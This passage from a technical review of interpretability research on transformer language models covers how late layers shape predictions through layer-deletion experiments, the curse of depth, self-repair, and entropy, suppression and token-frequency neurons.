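They then asked whether the direction of the vectors or their length (norm) matters for the prediction. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they compared the vectors of different tokens with the next-token distributions the model produced from them. In early layers, the angle between two vectors, which measures their difference in direction, was unrelated to the KL divergence between the distributions. In the last third of the layers, vectors at smaller angles produced more similar predictions. Ordinary distance, which also depends on length, showed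 no such relation.

To test direction alone, Haim and McNamee scaled all vectors to length one before averaging them. They then changed the original vector's direction to the average for the target, keeping its original length. At the last position, this edit shifted the answer when made in the last third of the layers, but not earlier. Changing only the length to the target's average had no consistent effect at any layer.

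The length edits failed partly because the final normalization removes any effect of length at the very end. Length could still matter in earlier layers, because later additions change the direction of a longer vector less. More surprisingly, direction edits at the input word also did very little, even in early layers where adding the difference between two months' vectors had worked. The study doesn't explain why, so its claim that direction controls predictions only in late layers is best supported for the last position.

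### What reaches the logits

If the final layers turn content into one specific token, they should discard much of the other information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that the part of the stream that the unembedding can read has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on narrowly constrained prompts. Even so, a surprising amount of the other information remains after the final layers.

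Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", requiring a one-word reply. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the best layer of the residual stream, from the tuned-lens logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer (the trajectory), and from various numbers of final logits. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The last column uses twice as many final logits as the model has layers, which is the same number of values as in the trajectory.

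| Recovered fact | Chance | Best layer | Yes/No trajectory | Two final logits | Larger set of final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the target object | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% |
| Its material | 50% | 84% | 69% | 50% | 71% |
| Its size | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% |
| Its position (nine squares) | 11% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 25% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

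The two final logits contain almost nothing but the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that a probe can also recover from them how much noise had been added to the image, but its error was 0.78, compared with 1.00 for guessing the average. A probe can recover the object's color as accurately from the larger set of logits as from the best layer. It can also recover properties that weren't in the question, though less accurately than those that were. Accuracy drops most for background details. When the question about a photograph didn't concern people, a probe on the best layer could detect whether a person was present with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was 73% with the larger set of logits and 92% with about six times as many logits.

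A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the full list of logits can preserve nearly all the information in the normalized final vector. Information is lost mainly when one looks at only a few tokens' logits. An intermediate layer always performed best, but the last layer usually did about as well.

Most of the surviving information has no visible effect on the answer because it is in the scores of tokens that the model is very unlikely to choose. It can still matter for privacy, since a probe identified the color 48% of the time using only the 20 highest logits per question, which many commercial services provide.

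### Where the boundaries agree

| Study | What changes | Earlier boundary | Later boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension is high | about 20% (OPT: 53%) | about 63% (OPT: 72%) |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Entropy is low | up to 20% | about 85% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions read by the lens are stable | about 20% | about 79% |
| Haim and McNamee | Output edits replace input edits | none | about 67% |

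Three of the four studies put a boundary near 20% depth, but their averages match partly by coincidence. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector grows at the first layer, while the peak in intrinsic dimension starts at about 20% depth. The later boundaries range from 63 to 85%, a gap of seven layers in a 32-layer model. That is too wide for a single event, although the models differed between studies. The studies agree only that something changes in the second half of the model.

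The shape of the hidden states can change without a change in what the layers do. For example, one token with almost no content can make the entropy of a whole text collapse. What the layers do can also change abruptly without an equally abrupt change in shape. In Haim and McNamee's experiments, the kind of edit that worked changed abruptly at two-thirds depth, but the number of dimensions filled by the vectors at the final token had already settled in earlier layers, and the link between angles and predictions developed only gradually.

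## Removing, skipping and swapping layers

Researchers test how much the prediction depends on a given layer by removing the layer or moving it, since measurements of hidden states can't show this. These changes are easy to make because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Without layer 10, layer 11 receives the stream as layer 9 left it.

Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely worsened the next-token predictions.

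### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They skipped a single layer in one experiment and swapped two adjacent layers in the other, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. They then compared each edited model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of varied text, without any retraining.

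The edited models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range evidently excludes edits to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so the exact order of these layers seems to matter less than having them all.

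Lad and colleagues also examined the outputs of swapped MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. After the earliest layers and up to about 50% depth, an MLP that ran one place too early produced output closer to its predecessor's usual output than to its own. In the second half, each MLP's output was much the same wherever it ran and had little in common with its neighbors' output. Neighboring MLPs therefore seem more interchangeable before the midpoint than after it.

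### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues added measurements on Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, 16 models in all. To explain the results, they proposed that computation passes through four stages.

The first is detokenization, in which the model joins tokens into words and names. Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens in the early layers and becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head about 6% of the way through the layers moves information from the earlier pieces of words such as "refurbishments" to the last piece. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors, which would explain why the model can't work without it.

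In the next stage, feature engineering, the model builds features that represent what the words mean in context. The researchers trained a probe to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At these depths, the logit lens still spread its probability over many possible next tokens, so the researchers infer that the model had not yet used the features for its prediction. That inference is weak, because the tuned lens finds the eventual top token at much earlier layers than the logit lens does.

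They call the third stage prediction ensembling. From about the model's midpoint, the logit lens converges on the final prediction, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% depth. To test whether these neurons work as a group, they trained probes on their activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than those on single neurons, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the neurons hold complementary information, but not that the model combines it as the probes do.

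In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model removes leftover content and sets its final confidence. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the MLPs write larger vectors. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice, the final prediction became more certain if the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating blocks at 80 to 90% depth also improved benchmark scores.

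The deletion experiments support separate roles for the earliest and latest layers. They don't distinguish feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because removing a layer from either stage does little damage. The evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens, the probe and the neuron counts, and Lad and colleagues describe all the boundaries between stages as approximate.

### Cutting out whole blocks

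If single layers are dispensable, perhaps many of them are. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested how many layers they could remove from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the block of n layers that changed the direction of the stream least, using the angular distance between its input and output at the last token:

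d = (1/π) arccos( h_l · h_(l+n) / (|h_l| |h_(l+n)|) )

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. After removing the block, they joined the layers on either side of it. In some runs they then "healed" the model by training small add-on matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount compared with the original training.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45 to 55% of layers removed for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly. It made a much bigger difference to next-token prediction, where the loss of healed models rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed. The removed layers had therefore been improving next-token predictions, even where removing them barely changed MMLU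 accuracy.

The most similar neighbors were usually deep layers, but the last layer was different. So Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers while keeping the last one. Without healing, Llama 2 70B soon did little better than guessing. With healing, it did about as well as when they chose the block carefully. Much of the damage apparently comes from a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, which a little training can repair. This helps explain why the early-exit experiments described earlier could skip less than 5% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, since they also dropped the last layer and used no healing.

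In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts review several such studies and likewise single out math as the exception to models' robustness.

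One wrong number can ruin a math solution, while a slip in an MMLU explanation may leave the chosen letter unchanged. A model that has become slightly worse at every token could therefore fail at math even if the removed layers had no special role in reasoning. The contrast is not only between long answers and multiple-choice questions, though, because HellaSwag is also multiple-choice.

### Do late layers build on earlier results?

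Csordás and colleagues asked whether late layers combine earlier results into new ones or only adjust the prediction for the current token. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems, and ran checks on other Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

Skipping a single layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' additions little, but affected the current prediction about as much as skipping a first-half layer did. The second-half layers were therefore important to the output but worked largely independently of each other.

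They then skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture explains part of this, because a layer at 90% depth can influence later positions only through attention in the remaining 10% of layers. But that limit tightens gradually with depth, while the effect fell sharply around the middle.

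Other measures changed at about the same depth. The logit lens started to converge on the final prediction, and each layer's addition became small relative to the stream. The additions also switched from mostly opposing what was already in the stream to mostly reinforcing it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the distribution for the current token and computes little that later tokens can reuse.

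They also looked for signs of multi-step reasoning within a single pass. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so problems with more steps should rely on deeper layers. To measure this they calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to chain together. They used only 20 examples per level, and an average over all layers could miss a step that depends on just a few of them. Edits to the unspoken steps themselves are a more direct test.

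Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its layers barely built on results from earlier positions until around 63% depth, where a single layer seemed to bring in most of the information at once. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic were another exception, as they used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference. A fixed depth of computation is therefore not inherent in transformers, and may partly result from training on general text.

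Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the transition in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. They used three markers: where layers switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum, and where their top five tokens overlap by more than 30%. The table gives the depths for GSM8K.

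| Model | Layers start to reinforce | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that these percentages don't change much with model size, so larger models have more layers on both sides of the transition. But the location of the transition within one model varies by 21 to 46 percentage points depending on the measure. By the first measure, a third or more of the layers in most of these models only refine the prediction, compared with 4 to 14% by the last.

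Neither training on long written-out reasoning nor harder problems consistently moved the transition deeper. In Qwen2.5-32B, the first measure was 69% for HellaSwag and 73% for both GSM8K and a high-school math competition. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models improve by writing more tokens rather than by computing more deeply for each one.

### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small contribution of deep layers to Pre-LN, a design that normalizes the stream before each sublayer reads it. Most current language models use Pre-LN. BERT and some other older models use Post-LN, which normalizes the stream after each sublayer has added its output. The paper's argument has four steps.

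1. Normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so at the start of training the outputs also have about the same size at every depth.
2. The model keeps adding these outputs to the stream, so the variance σ² of the stream's values grows. If the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, it grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially.
3. Normalization divides by σ. The larger the stream, the less a given change in it alters what the next sublayer receives. For a sublayer f, the derivative of the new stream with respect to the old one is I + f′(norm(h)) norm′(h), where I is the identity matrix and norm′(h) shrinks in proportion to 1/σ.
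4. When σ is large, only I is left, which means that the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

Suppose every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. After four layers the stream has a length of about 2, so the fifth layer's addition is half as long as the stream. After 100 layers the length is about 10, and the next addition turns the stream by only 6 degrees.

This example has linear growth, which *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives for Pre-LN models, whereas Sun and colleagues stress the exponential case. Linear growth weakens deep layers, but only gradually, so it can't by itself explain the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues saw halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. Training could also compensate by giving deep layers larger weights, although the usual penalty on large weights discourages this.

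*Mix-LN* (2024) provides the best evidence that normalization matters, comparing two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in their normalization. With Post-LN, removing early layers did little harm, but the last three layers were critical. With Pre-LN, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison and got the same result. In larger Pre-LN models (Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3), they found that removing a single deep layer hardly lowered MMLU scores, and sometimes raised them.

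Their fix, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l, so the input to layer 16 is a quarter of its usual size. Early layers still write at nearly full strength, but the variance now grows more slowly than the square of the depth. Models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters reached a lower loss with this change than with earlier normalization methods.

However, a lower loss doesn't prove that the deep layers do more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three measures of depth use and found no improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, which seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase depth use. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), LayerNorm Scaling gave worse results beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

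Extra layers can evidently help even when each contributes little. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out each other's errors. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that, in controlled comparisons, deeper models used their layers less effectively. Adding depth can thus improve a model's predictions without adding steps to its reasoning.

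Protein models offer a test outside human language because they learn from amino acid sequences. Many of them fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next amino acid. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) examined 26 models from seven families. In most, skipping late layers had little effect on computation at other positions. Skipping earlier layers had more effect, and the difference usually grew with model size. In the larger ProGen2 models, predictions of how mutations affect proteins hardly improved after about the halfway point in the layers.

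In contrast, ESM3, which also takes a protein's three-dimensional structure as input, barely improved at predicting mutation effects over the first 60% of its depth and improved mainly after that. Over those early layers, its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of input before the main computation starts. Their results show that late layers can be weak without training on next-token prediction, but the study doesn't test Sun and colleagues' explanation because it did not vary normalization.

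### Layers that undo each other

A layer can also appear to contribute little because the next one cancels part of its output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, adjacent layers typically had similarities between −0.15 and −0.3, with some as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second vector cancels a fifth of the first.

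The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Phi models. It develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to another by rescaling the first layer's addition before the second layer read it. The second layer opposed the addition more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they shrank it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the addition, the second layer often wrote something similar to what they had removed.

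The second layer's correction was selective, canceling some of the main directions in the first layer's addition almost completely and strengthening others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea, but the number of corrections per token does rise by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

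A feature found at one layer may therefore be gone at the next. But the corrections can't fully explain why models tolerate the loss of a layer, because GPT-2 models do so without showing this pattern.

### Self-repair and the limits of ablation

Self-repair, the Hydra effect described earlier, can also hide what a layer does. McGrath and colleagues found that other attention layers compensate for a missing one, and that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an earlier layer stops raising that score, the MLPs may lower it less.

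Suppose a layer normally adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". When the layer is removed, a later attention layer adds 1.2 more than usual and a late MLP subtracts 0.5 less, so the final logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 2. An experimenter who sees only the 0.3 might conclude that the layer contributes little.

Some networks learn to compensate for missing parts through dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random, but McGrath and colleagues also found this self-repair in models trained without dropout. They also found that removing one layer usually affects only a few later ones, so removing even a layer that contributes to the output normally has little effect on the rest of the network.

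Comparing a layer's direct effect with the total effect of removing it can reveal this kind of compensation. Removing several layers together can reveal redundancy, because the layers that would have compensated may also be gone. The results of Gromov and colleagues fit this pattern. Llama 2 models lost almost no accuracy on MMLU until about half of their layers were removed, and then dropped to chance.

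## Neurons and attention heads that adjust the output in the last layers

Removing a whole layer shows how much the prediction depends on it, but not what it contributes. In the last few layers, researchers can often work out what single neurons and attention heads contribute, because little computation remains between them and the logits. They found the main mechanisms in GPT-2 and other older models with at most 7 billion parameters. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm parts of that work and extend some of it to newer models.

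### Reading weights against the unembedding

Apart from a constant, an MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ a_i(x) w_i

Here w_i is the fixed vector of output weights that neuron i adds, scaled by its activation a_i(x). Multiplying w_i by the unembedding gives W_U w_i, a list with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each score is the amount the neuron adds to that token's logit per unit of activation, before the final normalization rescales everything. If a neuron's score for "tea" is 0.5 and its activation is 2, it raises the logit of "tea" by 1. This multiplies by about 2.7 the odds of "tea" against any token the neuron doesn't affect.

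Researchers can calculate these scores without running the model on any text. The scores leave out what later layers do with the neuron's output, so they are most reliable in the last layer. To check them, researchers ablate the neuron, usually by setting its activation to its average, and see whether the output changes as expected from the weights.

### Neurons that promote tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read neurons this way in a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, and graduate students looked for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of these tokens fitted a recognizable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The patterns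 found for random vectors in GPT-2 were rarely based on meaning (4% of tokens, compared with 25% for real neurons). One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

They then studied how a token reaches the top of the ranking in a 24-layer GPT-2, applying the unembedding before and after each MLP and scoring the ten neurons that contributed most. When an MLP moved the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stayed, these neurons added an average of 1.3 each to its logit. When an MLP pushed the leading candidate down the ranking, they still added 0.1 to that candidate's logit. The candidate fell mostly because neurons raised other tokens more.

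Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. They made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic by turning up ten neurons chosen for the tokens they appeared to promote, so what a neuron appears to promote does predict its effect on the output. However, their averages combine strong effects in both directions. Even when a token became the top prediction, the most negative of the neurons analyzed typically lowered its logit by almost 5. The analysis of these tokens also excluded any that first became the top prediction in the last layer, where later work found the most suppression.

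### Suppression near the end

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) sorts neurons by how their effects on token scores are distributed over the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years, and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One such neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space, and so start a new word, and lowers the scores of those that don't.

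Two statistics identify prediction and suppression neurons automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, and skew shows whether those scores are mostly positive or mostly negative. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about 50% depth, and suppression neurons increased sharply in number at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. Lad and colleagues later based their "residual sharpening" stage partly on similar counts.

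A suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years activates far more often when the next token is in fact a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it activates when a year is plausible but not certain. GPT-2 has many neurons that raise the scores of years and many that lower them, and if their errors are partly independent, combining them gives a better-calibrated probability than any one alone. The activation pattern is only indirect evidence for this explanation. Suppression neurons could also explain why McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token.

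### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head that does this in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers (about 92% depth). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text. This prediction causes the head to attend to the earlier "love" and lower the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

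Some of the evidence comes from the weights. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes when it attends there. McDougall and colleagues tested each set on every token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

- **Where it attends:** They gave the head a query consisting of one token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was the same token in the text.
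- **What it writes:** When the head attended to a single token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most for 85% of the vocabulary.

To find out how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens predicted most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowers the token's own score. They compared the result with an ablation that replaced the head's whole direct effect by its average:

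effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

Here D_kept and D_ablated are the average KL divergences from the normal output. On ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. This is strong evidence because the text is varied, while most detailed studies of heads use one artificial task. The study doesn't explain exactly when the head suppresses a repeated word or by how much, which matters because the repeated word is often the correct next word.

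Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair described earlier. GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave some milk to" with "John", mainly because three heads copy the name to the output. When those heads are removed, later heads partly compensate. Two copy-suppressing heads account for 39% of this compensation, because they no longer have a strong prediction of "John" to suppress. Other heads start to promote the name when the original three are missing, so GPT-2 Small seems to have true backups as well.

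### Lowering confidence without changing the ranking

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output weights seemed to do almost nothing. Its effect on token scores varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's, yet its output weights were the fifteenth largest in the model. Training penalizes large weights, so these probably served some purpose. A last-layer neuron can influence only the current prediction, and the only step besides the unembedding through which it could do so is the final normalization.

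Suppose the logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" are 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A neuron then doubles the length of the residual stream by adding a vector that lies entirely in directions the unembedding maps to zero. Normalization now divides the stream by twice as much, which halves the part that determines the logits. The logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

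The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model is less confident, with the entropy of the token probabilities rising from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Doubling the original vector's length this way requires adding a vector about 1.7 times as long, because the two are perpendicular. That helps explain why these entropy neurons have such large weights, although real ones usually have smaller effects than the one in this example.

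This requires directions that the unembedding ignores. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for them by ranking the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops to almost zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. The paper calls these the effective null space, because amplification in a true null space would be exactly zero. All six entropy neurons selected in the last layer wrote almost entirely to this space.

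They then set each neuron's activation to its average on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the normalization's divisor fixed at its original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. Studies that fix the divisor to calculate direct effects, as McGrath and colleagues did, would therefore miss much of what these neurons do.

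Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They treated the 40 weakest of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 directions as the null space.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. This slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

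The neuron also lowers the model's confidence on repeated text, where it had the largest effect of the entropy neurons tested. When GPT-2 Small reads a passage of 100 tokens twice, it predicts the second copy very confidently. Capping the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy made the model even more confident, cutting the entropy on the second copy by up to 70%. Three attention heads in the middle of the model, at 50% and 58% depth, help detect the repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on the first copy. Researchers have thus traced how something detected in the middle layers changes the output distribution without itself becoming a predicted word.

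*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the role of normalization. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model fine-tuned to run without normalization, the same ablation changed neither. The small change in loss also shows that these neurons matter little to average performance, though they may have a large effect on particular texts.

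*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why chat models often differ in confidence from their base models. It found mostly the same entropy neurons before and after post-training. For the neurons found in both, the ratio relating the size of the output weights to how much their scores vary across the vocabulary was also very similar. But the paper compared only the weights, so the neurons might still activate more or less strongly after post-training.

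### Common and rare words

A model that can't predict the next token from context can still do better than chance by predicting common tokens. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less certain a prediction is, the closer it is to the token frequencies in the training data. They also found neurons in the last layer that move the prediction closer to or further from these frequencies, and named them token frequency neurons.

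A token frequency neuron adds roughly c × ln f to each token's logit, where f is the token's frequency and c depends on the neuron's activation. This multiplies the token's probability by f^c, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and "Paris" 0.01%, a c of 0.1 raises the probability of "the" relative to "Paris" by a factor of about 1.9. Researchers tested this by ablating neurons while restoring the component of the logits that follows log frequency. For token frequency neurons, restoring that component undid a substantial part of the ablation's effect.

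One of these neurons has weights that lower common tokens and raise rare ones, yet when its activation rises, the output moves closer to plain token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering them brings the output closer to those frequencies. This bias towards common tokens appears in the model's own output, so it doesn't depend on a lens, unlike the common-word guesses that Gupta and colleagues read from early layers.

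Follow-up studies looked for neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that a small group of neurons with particularly strong influence develops during training, some boosting rare tokens and others suppressing them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) also identified such neurons by ablation in the last MLP. According to *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), the model uses extra specialist neurons for rare tokens that it doesn't use for common ones. These neurons are scattered across the MLP, and attention in the preceding layers looks much the same for rare and common tokens (a correlation of 0.89). The last MLP therefore seems to treat rare tokens differently without a separate route through the model.

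### From selected neurons to typical ones

These results suggest that the final layers of older models choose among candidate tokens and set how confident the prediction is. But researchers picked most of the components because their weights or effects looked unusual, so they may not be typical. Only 1 to 5% of neurons in the GPT-2 study had close counterparts in models trained from other random starting points. In later layers, nearly all of these universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons, but most neurons in those layers weren't universal.

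Universal neurons seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing them changed the output far more than removing all the other neurons did. But the universal neurons in the early layers appeared especially important, so this result is weaker evidence about those in the final layers.

In late 2026, researchers actively debated whether typical neurons are understandable. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in language models have a clear function. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because the same neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, and had turned to learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders.

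Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 90% depth, activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs, which have little else in common, doesn't mention the name.

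The example also shows why weights have become harder to interpret. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts mainly as a gate while the other can be positive or negative. Whenever the "John" neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of its weight vector. Someone who read the weights without checking the activation's sign would think the neuron suppresses "John".

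Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which accounts for later layers, to read neurons far from the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This only partly answers the old objection that single neurons represent unrelated concepts, since a neuron can still add different concepts on different occasions, for example by changing sign.

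They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That seems to conflict with Belrose and colleagues' finding that representations drift from layer to layer. Both could be right if later layers respond similarly to a vector wherever it is added, but the unembedding decodes earlier layers poorly because it receives only the last layer's output in training. A stable meaning would also help explain why models still work when two middle layers are swapped.

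*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, found that adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did, so the vectors have predictable effects on behavior.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Readable neurons are more useful if a prediction depends on only a few of them, as it does for narrow choices. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their averages, the gap between the logits of the two verb forms stayed almost the same as in the full model. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features and, unlike the latter, leave no reconstruction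 error.

Models use many more neurons to predict ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many small MLPs for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected MLPs raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one dominant function. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

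The result for one model doesn't carry over directly to others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token grew about twentyfold, because larger models have many more neurons. Fully explaining a single prediction may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

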